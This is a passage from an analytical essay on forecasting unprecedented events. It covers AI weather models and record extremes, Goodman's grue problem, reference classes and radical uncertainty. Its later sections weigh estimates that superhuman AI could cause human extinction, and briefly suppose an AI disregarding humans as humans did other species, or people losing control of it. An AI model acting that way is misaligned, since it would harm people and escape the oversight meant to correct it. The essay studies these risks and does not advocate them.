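Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models and the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model on real weather records, cases in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind exceeded anything in the training period. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the land data for 2020 alone contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. The AI models were mostly better over all weather, but the physics-based model was better on the records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a limited ability to extrapolate.

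Two studies published in October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 37, 39, 41 or 43°C, and the local record is 40°C. The single forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average, 40°C, and over many such days its errors cancel out. But if it is scored only on the days that broke the record, when the temperature averaged 42°C, it looks 2 degrees too low. On the days that broke the record by more than 2 degrees, it looks 3 degrees too low. The forecast seems worse the more extreme the event, even though it is as good as an average can be. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens to any ideal average forecast when it is scored only on outcomes above a threshold, provided that some outcomes could have fallen below it.

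The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast close to this kind of average. The physics-based model runs one simulation, which could produce any of the four temperatures in the example. It would predict a record on half of such days, which is the right frequency, while the average forecast would never predict one.

But selection can't fully explain why the physics-based model came closer to the size of the records. If the model contained no more information than the average, its results on the record-breaking days would also average 40°C, the same 2 degrees too low.

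For temperature, the result may depend partly on which data are treated as the true weather. No complete set of measurements covers the globe, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction, either ERA5 or the analysis from which the physics-based model starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues used both to score two-day forecasts of the same set of heat records from 2020. GraphCast, one of the AI models, had a typical error of 1.4°C against both. The physics-based model's error was 2.3°C against ERA5 and 0.9°C against its own centre's analysis, so GraphCast was more accurate against ERA5 but less accurate against the analysis. For wind, the physics-based model had the smaller error on observed records under every combination they tried, so the finding that AI models underestimate record winds looks more reliable.

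*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) similarly finds that the physics-based model forecasts records far more often than the AI models do, which helps it when only extreme events count and hurts it when false alarms carry a heavy penalty. It also finds that the forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates all the forecasts in the same way and finds that the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, are usually the most informative, including at record levels.

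### Probabilities for record heat

A fairer comparison uses probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day, and the share of its members above the old record is the forecast probability that the record will be broken. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, an AI system.

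These figures also count only the days when a record was broken, so a system that forecast extreme heat every day would look excellent. A score that penalises both false alarms and misses is better evidence, and on that score WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better for records three days ahead. It also predicted records about as often as they happened, so its better score didn't come from predicting them too often.

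The physics-based ensemble's poor result is weak evidence against physics-based modelling. A routine statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from earlier years, reduced its share of complete misses to 9 to 16 per cent, though the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. At weather stations, which neither AI system had trained on directly, about half of the records were hotter than every AI ensemble member had forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

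Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further past the record. In two-day heat forecasts, these scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it (using the standard deviation of yearly extremes at each place). Only 28 observations were that extreme, and many may have come from the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without a record. At the old record, such days accounted for about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's advantage, and its forecasts were 3 per cent worse on days when a record did fall. Correctly giving record heat a low probability is a real skill, but it differs from predicting when a record will fall. On the same score for wind, one of the four AI ensembles kept its advantage throughout, two lost theirs at more extreme thresholds on longer forecasts,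 and one never had an advantage.

### New to a place or new to the world

All these records were local, meaning the highest temperature for a given place and month, but the AI models had trained on data from the whole globe. The 40°C that Britain reached for the first time in July 2022 is an ordinary summer temperature in much of the Middle East. A model that applies what it learned there to London is combining conditions from its training data, which is much easier than predicting heat that no place has ever had.

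In 2024 a storm brought Dubai roughly twice the heaviest rainfall for the region in AI weather models' training data. Messori and colleagues report that two of these models forecast it up to eight days ahead, and that other researchers attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. The hurricane experiments fit the same pattern, since the model handled Category 5 storms much better when its training data lacked them only in the Atlantic than when it lacked them throughout the tropics.

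The hurricane failure and the success on record heat are therefore compatible. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. To show that AI models can forecast weather with no precedent anywhere in the world, researchers would have to remove similar events in all regions from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did.

Messori and colleagues describe a simpler test of this kind that Scher and Messori ran in 2019. They trained a neural network to imitate a well-known mathematical model of chaotic motion. The network did this almost perfectly when the training data covered all of the model's behaviour, but very poorly on any part they left out.

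### How much of this applies to advanced AI

The invented technology, at 30 per cent of paid hours, is outside the range of a record of national economies, but it might not be outside the range for smaller places. A town whose only mine closes can lose a third of its paid work within a year. A forecaster could add such towns to the record, which would put the target inside the range, as the storms outside the tropics did for low pressure. But a miner can move away or take a job that no machine can do, so the towns may match the target's number without sharing its mechanism.

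AI weather models also have advantages that models of past technologies lack. They are trained on about four decades of data, with several snapshots of the entire atmosphere per day, and the same physics applies throughout. Because they forecast only days ahead, their developers can soon check whether they were right. Ten technologies over two centuries provide far less data. The success of AI ensembles on record heat is therefore poor evidence that a base-rate model could forecast the effects of advanced AI.

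The engineering failures transfer more easily because they come from how the methods behave where they have no data. The engineering tests also went only fairly modestly beyond their data. The glazing in the hidden buildings was 1.6 times the largest in the training data, while the technology's share of hours is three times the largest on record.

The average coverage of 46 per cent in the five extrapolations should not be used as the chance that an interval for AI will contain the true value. That would treat concrete, power plants and yacht hulls as the reference class for forecasts about AI, and the results varied too much between problems to support a forecast about even a sixth engineering problem.

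In the engineering tests, coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most, so Lawal and colleagues recommend monitoring the errors as soon as a few outcomes from the new conditions are available. A forecaster could do the same as automation moves beyond the range of the historical data. If a model fitted to technologies that automated up to 10 per cent of hours is already badly wrong at 12 per cent, the forecaster should not trust its interval at 30 per cent. An accurate prediction at 12 per cent would be weaker evidence about the model's reliability at 30 per cent, because a relationship can hold just outside the data and change further out.

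## Which past patterns may be projected onto a new technology

A model that has been right about every case so far may still be wrong about the next one. In 1739 David Hume argued that we have no reason to expect past patterns to continue. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, sets out the argument as a dilemma. We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread always has. This assumes that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Pure logic can't establish this assumption, because there is no contradiction in a loaf that poisons us. Experience can't either, because arguing that nature will stay uniform since it always has been already relies on the assumption. Hume accepted that people will go on making such inferences, but thought that they do so from habit.

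Hume's problem affects every forecast equally, so it gives no special reason to distrust a forecast about AI. The philosopher Nelson Goodman later raised a more relevant problem. Even if the future will resemble the past, it could do so in many ways, and these lead to different predictions.

### Green and grue

Goodman's example concerns emeralds. Choose a future time t, such as the start of 2030. The definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives it, is in substance:

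an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue

Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also grue, because it was examined before t. The same stones therefore provide as many confirming cases for "all emeralds are grue" as for "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations disagree about an emerald first examined after t, which would be blue if it were grue.

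No rule about the form of a definition can explain why we should prefer "green" to "grue". "Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition contains a date. But Goodman imagined people whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. These people would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem artificial to them for the same reason.

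A property is projectible if we may reasonably expect its past pattern to hold in new cases. Conducting electricity is projectible for copper, so one piece that conducts is evidence that other pieces will too. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the others are. Henderson's example is someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one.

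### One record and three forecasts

Suppose that employment had eventually risen after every major technology in history. A forecaster could summarise this record in at least three ways:

1. Technologies raise employment.
2. Technologies that can't do most human work raise employment.
3. Technologies raise employment if they can't do most human work, and lower it if they can.

If no past technology could do most human work, all three patterns fit the record perfectly. For an AI system that could do so, the first pattern predicts a rise in employment, the second makes no prediction, and the third predicts a fall. The third has the same structure as "grue", except that it depends on a level of capability instead of a date.

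The comparison with grue is inexact because what a machine can do may well affect whether the workers it displaces find other jobs, whereas nobody has any reason to think that the date an emerald is examined affects its colour. The birthday example is closer. A 39-year-old has had 39 birthdays under the age of 40, but growing older produced that record and is about to end it. If each new technology takes over some of the work that earlier ones left to people, the run of recoveries in employment could end in a similar way. Whether it does depends on how quickly new work appears, which we cannot predict from the number of past recoveries.

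Building a base-rate model requires the same kind of judgement. A forecaster who describes technologies only by the share of hours they automate assumes that, for a given share, the range of work a machine can do makes no difference. Choosing a kernel also involves a judgement about what is projectible. One of the hybrid kernels described earlier predicts every past case exactly as the Gaussian kernel does, but at 30 per cent of hours it gives a forecast of 47 per cent instead of about 100. Although this hybrid, a mathematical version of grue, looks contrived, the record contains no evidence against it.

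### Entrenchment, natural kinds and simplicity

Goodman's own solution was to look at which words people have used in past predictions. People have made many predictions about green things and none about grue things, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict and fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule is to project the one with the better entrenched words. If neither has better entrenched words, the rule allows projecting neither.

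People have made far more predictions about "technology" than about "technology that can't do most human work", so Goodman's rule favours the forecast that AI will raise employment. But people had little reason to use the longer phrase while it applied to every technology. Entrenchment is a sensible test for excluding words that philosophers invent as counterexamples, but it is much less reliable when something new makes an old distinction important for the first time.

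W. V. Quine answered that "green" picks out a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature, and "grue" does not. Norton (2003) objects in *A Material Theory of Induction* that nobody has a universal account of natural kinds. In practice, scientists find them by looking at the central terms of their current theories. That works for chemical elements, but "technology" covers ploughs, vaccines and chatbots, which have little in common. A forecaster could choose a narrower group, such as labour-saving machines or newly arrived intelligent agents, but AI arguably belongs to both of these groups, and they suggest very different futures.

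Which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language in which it is stated, as Goodman's imaginary speakers show, so simplicity does not clearly favour "technologies raise employment", even though it is the shortest of the three summaries. In a numerical model, simplicity also depends on the units. The straight line through the invented record gives a forecast of 278 per cent at 30 per cent of hours. If the forecaster measures the share of hours in doublings instead of percentage points, a straight line gives 110 per cent. Both forecasts are impossible, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, because both lines have two adjustable numbers and fit the ten cases about equally well, with total squared errors of 1.62 and 1.74.

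Norton (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general principle connects simpler hypotheses with the truth, and that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about their subject. The Akaike information criterion also depends on strong assumptions. The criterion gave the logistic curve more weight than the step model earlier, but that is no evidence that the logistic curve still holds at 30 per cent of hours.

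### Facts that license a prediction

Norton's own answer starts from two inferences that have the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Chemists trust the first because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though a few elements, such as sulphur, come in forms with different melting points. The second is unreliable because "wax" refers to many different mixtures. Norton concludes that facts about the subject matter make an induction good, and that no universal rule can replace them. In *induction and confirmation (material)*, a summary of this research, Norton calls the threat of grue "greatly overrated".

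Learning more facts can change whether a past record should be projected onto new cases. Before modern chemistry, people had failed to turn lead into gold and had also failed to turn inorganic matter into organic matter. Chemists later learned that the first is impossible by chemical means, while the second only required the right method. Nobody could have told the two apart by counting failures. Similarly, if no machine has ever done a particular job, we can't tell from that record alone whether the job is impossible for machines or only requires the right method.

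On Norton's theory, a forecaster who expects employment to recover after AI has to identify the fact that justifies this expectation. The most likely candidate is that displaced workers could always move to work that machines couldn't do more cheaply. That would still be true with a better tractor, but it may not be true with an AI system that can do most of the other work as well. If it isn't, past recoveries are no longer a reason to expect another. That alone wouldn't justify predicting a lasting fall, which would require a further fact, for example that machines will also take most of the new jobs as they appear.

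Norton believes this theory avoids Hume's problem. He argues that each licensing fact depends on earlier inductions, which depend on other facts, and that the chain may end harmlessly in ordinary experience. Henderson reports doubts about whether Norton can do without general rules, and the philosopher Elliott Sober thought that an endless chain of assumptions leaves the sceptic's challenge unanswered. A forecaster can use the theory without settling that dispute. Of the four answers, it is the most useful for a technology without precedent, because people can check whether a particular fact about the labour market still holds.

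### No free lunch

No learning algorithm, however clever, can make these judgements unnecessary. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict, from the previous days alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any method of prediction, however sensible, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time.

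Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. A forecaster who chose the model with the worst cross-validation results would then do as well, on average, as one who chose the best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly argues that we have no basis for ranking the hypotheses of two scientists with different methods until we know something about the world.

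Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all eight histories as if they were equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of a tasty breakfast tomorrow is 50 per cent even after a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row. The assumption itself rules out learning from experience, which is why no method learns under it, and they find that Wolpert gives no good argument for it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise says that learning is possible only if we exclude such cases.

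A weaker result holds without the averaging. Any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but point out that most standard methods also need a model, which is the set of relationships that the user considers possible. Mathematicians can then prove that a method works well relative to the model. For example, if the true relationship is in the model, a Bayesian forecaster with a suitable prior will, as data accumulate, predict almost as well as someone who knew the truth. Cross-validation is also better, relative to a model, than choosing the method with the worst cross-validation score.

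This defends the methods well, but it leaves the choice of model to the user. The defence is also weaker outside the range of the data, because the guarantees concern new cases from the same source as the old ones. For the technology at 30 per cent of hours, the forecaster needs knowledge about automation to justify both the model and its use that far outside the historical record.

### "AI is different, so precedent does not apply"

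Applied to employment, the full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Employment recovered after past technologies.
2. AI differs from all of them in some respect.
3. Employment recovered because of a condition that this difference removes.
4. Therefore the past recoveries are no reason to expect a recovery after AI.

People often skip the third step. Without it, the argument would rule out every precedent, since each new case differs from all earlier ones in some way, if only in its date. Some people also add a fifth step, that employment will not recover, which does not follow from the other four.

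The second premise, that AI differs from earlier technologies, is too vague to assess until the difference is specified. People usually mean AI's speed, its breadth or its contribution to its own development. A difference that matters for one pattern may be irrelevant to another. For example, AI's breadth is a reason to doubt that employment will recover, but hardly a reason to forecast a data centre's completion date without considering how often large building projects run late.

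One way to test an argument against projecting a past pattern is to ask whether it would also have ruled out patterns that continued to hold. When most Americans still lived on farms, someone could have argued that earlier recoveries in employment were no guide because no machine had ever replaced most of a country's workers. That difference was real, but employment still recovered because farm machinery left most other kinds of work to people.

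In 1960, a critic of von Foerster's population formula could have correctly made the same argument, saying that falling birth rates would make the coming decades different. Two examples can't establish how often such arguments succeed, and a fair count would have to include the many forgotten claims of novelty.

The argument can also become impossible to refute, because a defender can respond to any obstacle that has limited past technologies by imagining an AI system capable enough to get around it. No observation of existing systems could then count against the argument. A defender can avoid this by specifying the system's abilities in advance and saying what evidence would show that its difference from past technologies doesn't matter.

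Optimists use the argument too. The forum post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, addressed to ambitious people, argues that base rates for start-ups and research careers are becoming as obsolete as travel times from the age of horses. It holds that projects can still fail completely, but that the best possible results are now orders of magnitude better. A mathematics researcher commented that AI tools sped up their work by 1.25 times at best. That figure may be out of date, since Cotra concluded in 2026 that AI had probably doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. But working faster does not necessarily make people more successful, because their rivals have the same tools. The old base rate for start-ups may therefore still hold, even if founders now work very differently.

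### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence causes human extinction. Each class treats AI as a new member of a familiar group. The table gives the estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest and highest estimate (%) | Weighted average (%) |
|---|---|---|
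| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0 and 67 | 6.7 |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6 and 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 and 58.5 | 2.3 |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 and 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 and 0.056 | 0.005 |

Freitas-Groff concludes that the prior for extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The method of averaging alone makes a large difference. The ordinary average is about 4 per cent, while the geometric average, which gives very low estimates much more influence, is about 0.03 per cent.

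The choice of reference class can change a base rate greatly even when the underlying facts are the same. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. If the reference class is humans, the extinction rate is 50 per cent. If it is the eight species of great ape, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average is about 6 per cent. For all 450 or so species of primate, it is 0.1 per cent. A forecast for AI based on these figures therefore depends on whether AI is thought to resemble a human, an ape or a primate.

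The choice of timescale raises the same problem. Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions. If AI acts at the speed of a biological species, the human precedent implies almost no risk within 50 years. If its effects depend instead on how much computation it performs, the full rate applies within that period. Freitas-Groff gave the two assumptions equal weight.

No invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the estimate for the class of threatening inventions comes from a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2 + 2n), where n is the number of threatening inventions so far. Counting about 7 gives 6 per cent, and counting about 80 gives 0.6 per cent. Freitas-Groff warns that these figures depend heavily on the prior and that deciding which inventions would have seemed threatening is subjective.

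A critic might call this exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a fair defence. The table shows, for instance, that someone who takes the human effect on other species as the best precedent should be much more worried than someone who starts from asteroids.

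The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 reflects the classes and methods that one person considered, so it is not a confidence interval. The true risk could be outside it, and there is no reason to think the middle is more likely than the ends. The figures in the range aren't all equally reasonable either, because some of the classes have little to do with AI. For example, a car recall and an AI takeover are both "product defects" only in a very loose sense.

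Applying the species class to AI is speculative, so Freitas-Groff overstates the results by describing them as a "non-speculative case for concern". Animals died out through hunting, disease and habitat loss, and AI might cause none of these. Freitas-Groff answers that all of these are examples of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AI could do the same. This is the right kind of answer, because it gives a mechanism that the old cases and the new one might share. But people disagree about whether advanced AI systems would behave that way, and counting the animal species that humans wiped out can't settle the question.

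## Radical uncertainty and the claim that novel events can be forecast

Estimates of extinction risk from AI based on reference classes ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Someone who finds that range absurd can look for a better reference class or conclude that nobody should put a number on such an event. Economists were defending the second view long before AI was a concern.

### "We simply do not know"

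In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) grouped probabilities by how alike the cases behind them are. Throws of a die are alike in every way that matters, so anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. Buildings differ, so an insurer has to count past fires, and the resulting rate describes the whole group better than any single building. Knight thought a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because too few past decisions are similar enough to show how likely the manufacturer is to be wrong. He called uncertainty that people can measure "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind they can't, such as the manufacturer's.

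Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, distinguished degrees of uncertainty. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about the most uncertain matters, such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention.

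The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the idea of radical uncertainty, which proponents say nobody can usefully put into probabilities, in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. They think "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis in the next ten years. They dismiss forecasting tournaments because the questions are about well-defined events, such as who will win an election in Bolivia, and so leave no room for something that nobody thought to list.

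Knight and Keynes both conceded more than people usually remember. Knight wrote that "nothing in the universe of experience is absolutely unique", and that business people do judge the odds, including the odds that their own estimate is wrong. Keynes said that the need to act forces us to behave as if we had calculated probabilities. Their complaint was about what such numbers are based on. As an argument against forecasting unprecedented events, it has three steps:

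1. A probability is usable only if it comes from a frequency, a trusted mechanism or a forecaster with a proven record.
2. An unprecedented event has no frequency, no trusted mechanism and no forecaster who has proved themselves on events like it.
3. A number for such an event is therefore a guess, and it misleads anyone who takes it for a measurement.

### Extinction risk and public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to AI in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. For example, a company that loses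 money because the state bans open releases of AI models can ask how the 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk was reached.

They argue that the probability of extinction from AI can't come from a frequency. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data set, which is good enough for an insurer. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are so different from extinction caused by AI that they provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

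Forecasters also have no equations for the main unknowns in AI, which are technical progress and how people govern it. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from size to frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky enough to ruin agriculture.

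The remaining reason to accept a forecast of a novel event is trust in the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record would not persuade anyone, because being good at forecasting elections is no evidence that someone can forecast an alien landing.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought likely to increase the risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer in the essay is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This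 is a reasonable political principle, but it does not follow from ignorance about the odds.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on measurement. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, though they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test repeatedly whether it can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They also want society to become more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence. Resilience helps against many different failures, so it suits people who distrust the probabilities, but it costs money and somebody still has to decide how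 much to spend.

### The odds implied by a decision

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. Someone who refuses to put a probability on the loss still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. If they buy it to save money, they are acting as if the probability is above 1 per cent, and if they decline, they are acting as if it is below.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) used this reasoning against Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because tournaments on everyday questions reveal nothing about the size of catastrophes. Taleb's side recommends precaution against risks that could bring down a whole system, but admits that some claims of such risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone could recognise the frivolous claims without tacitly judging how probable they are. If no such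 judgement is possible, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story can block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

Some defenders of answering "I don't know" think people can make decisions without estimating probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends inventing options, criticising them in proportion to the importance of the decision, and choosing the one that best survives the criticism. But it is hard to see how the criticism would work if nobody could object that a feared outcome is too unlikely to worry about.

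So people can't avoid judging likelihood. But a sceptic can agree with this, as Keynes did, without accepting that the judgements are any good. You can also tell very little from a decision about the probability behind it. Someone who buys the safeguard might put the chance of the loss at 2 per cent or at 60 per cent.

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving numerical probabilities for novel events. Landing people on Mars by 2050 may be unlikely, but reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then is far less likely, and conveying the difference takes either a long list of adjectives or a percentage. Alexander also argues that a trader would do better over many questions by using the figures of Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, than by replacing them with others. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17 per cent chance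 of impeachment, he sees no reason to deny that 17 per cent is the chance.

One worry is that 17 per cent sounds as if it rests on a lot of evidence. Alexander replies that a probability is not meant to show how much the forecaster knows. The probability of heads is 50 per cent both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin suspected of being biased in an unknown direction. Readers who want to know how much evidence supports a forecast can ask the forecaster.

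That works in conversation, but readers of a published forecast usually can't ask which kind of 50 per cent it gives, and the difference affects what they should do. After ten heads in a row, the estimated chance of heads stays at 50 per cent for a coin known to be fair, but should rise a long way for the suspect coin. Someone who can wait before deciding would want to know which kind they have. Alexander also holds that complete ignorance about whether AI could destroy the world would mean a probability of 50 per cent. As with Laplace's rule, that figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Alexander argues more convincingly that nobody is completely ignorant here. Past technologies have not destroyed the world, which suggests a low figure, but AI is more likely to do so than a trivial invention, so the estimate can't rest only on a count of harmless technologies.

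### Splitting a novel event into familiar parts

In Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Tetlock defends comparing seemingly unique events with past ones, using the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had left by 2015, so the event looked unique, but it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before.

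Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster for the prediction site Metaculus, recommends loose comparisons when no close precedent exists. For example, a nuclear war would differ from a conventional one but might escalate in a similar way. He also suggests projecting a chain of events forward, just as a pedestrian can see that a car is about to hit them without knowing how often cars hit people.

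De Neufville's example of an unprecedented event is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Its designers worried that the fireball might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, because most of the energy would radiate away, and they were right. But they also acknowledged a "distinct possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complex way they had not analysed. Contrary to the sceptics' second step, a trusted mechanism can support a forecast about something that has never happened. In this case, though, even the designers left room for error.

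Splitting an event into parts is most useful when only one part is new. Take the technology that automates 30 per cent of paid hours. For it to cause a lasting fall in employment, firms have to adopt it widely, displaced workers have to fail to find other work, and governments have to fail to make up for the loss. Suppose that precedents for adoption suggest 80 per cent, and precedents for government failure, given the other two steps, suggest 50 per cent. Nobody knows the middle figure, so the forecast is

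0.8 × ? × 0.5 = 0.4 × ?

The answer is between 0 and 40 per cent, because the familiar parts rule out anything higher. The forecaster now knows which question to study.

The method can go wrong in several ways. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and a government facing mass unemployment may not behave like governments in the historical record. Errors also multiply, so if each of five estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5, their product is too high by a factor of about 7.6. A chain also covers only the route the forecaster thought of, so the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes has to be added.

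For extinction from AI, the steps without precedent matter most. Precedents may help forecast how fast companies build data centres or how governments react to accidents. But splitting the forecast into steps does not reduce Narayanan and Kapoor's two central uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it. The reply therefore succeeds against a general objection to forecasting new events, but for AI extinction it provides only an upper bound on the probability.

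### Whether skill on ordinary questions carries over

In the tournaments that made superforecasters famous, the organisers chose questions about events they expected to have a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues report that, on more than 400 such questions, the program's error scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its competitors and the official control group. They accept that the gains should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but add that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before skill stopped helping, because nobody had tested it.

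Rough curves based on earlier tournaments illustrate how much forecasting skill can help. To catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16 per cent of harmless cases and an ordinary forecaster in 31 per cent. To catch 99 per cent of threats, they would raise false alarms in 90 and 96 per cent of harmless cases, respectively. Better forecasting therefore helps much less when someone wants to catch almost every threat, as many people do with extinction.

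Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a tendency to exaggerate rare risks would never show up in a track record. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who gives the same forecasts, except that they never give a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score, both common scoring rules.

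Those numbers depend on giving the forecasters different questions, most of them about everyday events. If both answer the same questions, and the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, about a thousand questions are enough with the logarithmic score. Detecting gross exaggeration takes fewer. If someone gives 300 independent risks a 1 per cent chance each and none of them happens, that result had only a 5 per cent chance if the forecasts were right. A tournament about rare events could therefore expose inflated estimates, but it would have to be about coups, floods and bank failures, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens would still apply.

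Kay and King's objection that tournaments exclude surprises is easier to answer. Chivers (2020), reviewing their book for UnHerd, replies that numerical forecasts can allow for radical uncertainty. A forecaster can list the candidates for the Bolivian presidency and reserve some probability for an outcome that is not on the list. This allows for a surprise, although the forecaster has to judge how much probability to reserve and still can't tell from it what the surprise would be.

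### Ranges, and what they cost

Probability estimates can mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15 per cent chance of doom from AI as techno-optimistic, a word Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for a figure about a thousand times lower. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But banning the numbers would not remove the fears, and it would make it harder to notice when two people who both call a risk "serious" disagree about its probability by a factor of 100.

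A middle position is to publish a range. This shows readers that the evidence doesn't single out one figure, and a range is sometimes enough to make a decision. The $10 million safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 1 per cent, so a range of 2 to 20 per cent is enough to justify buying it, and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent is enough to reject it.

The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 contains the threshold, so the buyer needs a further rule to decide. A buyer who acts on the top of the range must buy this safeguard and every other one for which somebody can defend an alarming estimate, which brings back the veto that Tetlock and colleagues warned about. If the buyer acts on an average of the range instead, they are using a single probability after all.

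Caution can also mean missing a certain profit. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30 to 70 per cent chance and values each bet using the least favourable probability in that range. One bet costs £40 and pays £100 if the event happens. At 30 per cent it is worth £30, so the forecaster declines it. Another costs £40 and pays £100 if the event doesn't happen. At 70 per cent it is also worth £30, so the forecaster declines it too. Buying both would have cost £80 and returned £100 whatever happened.

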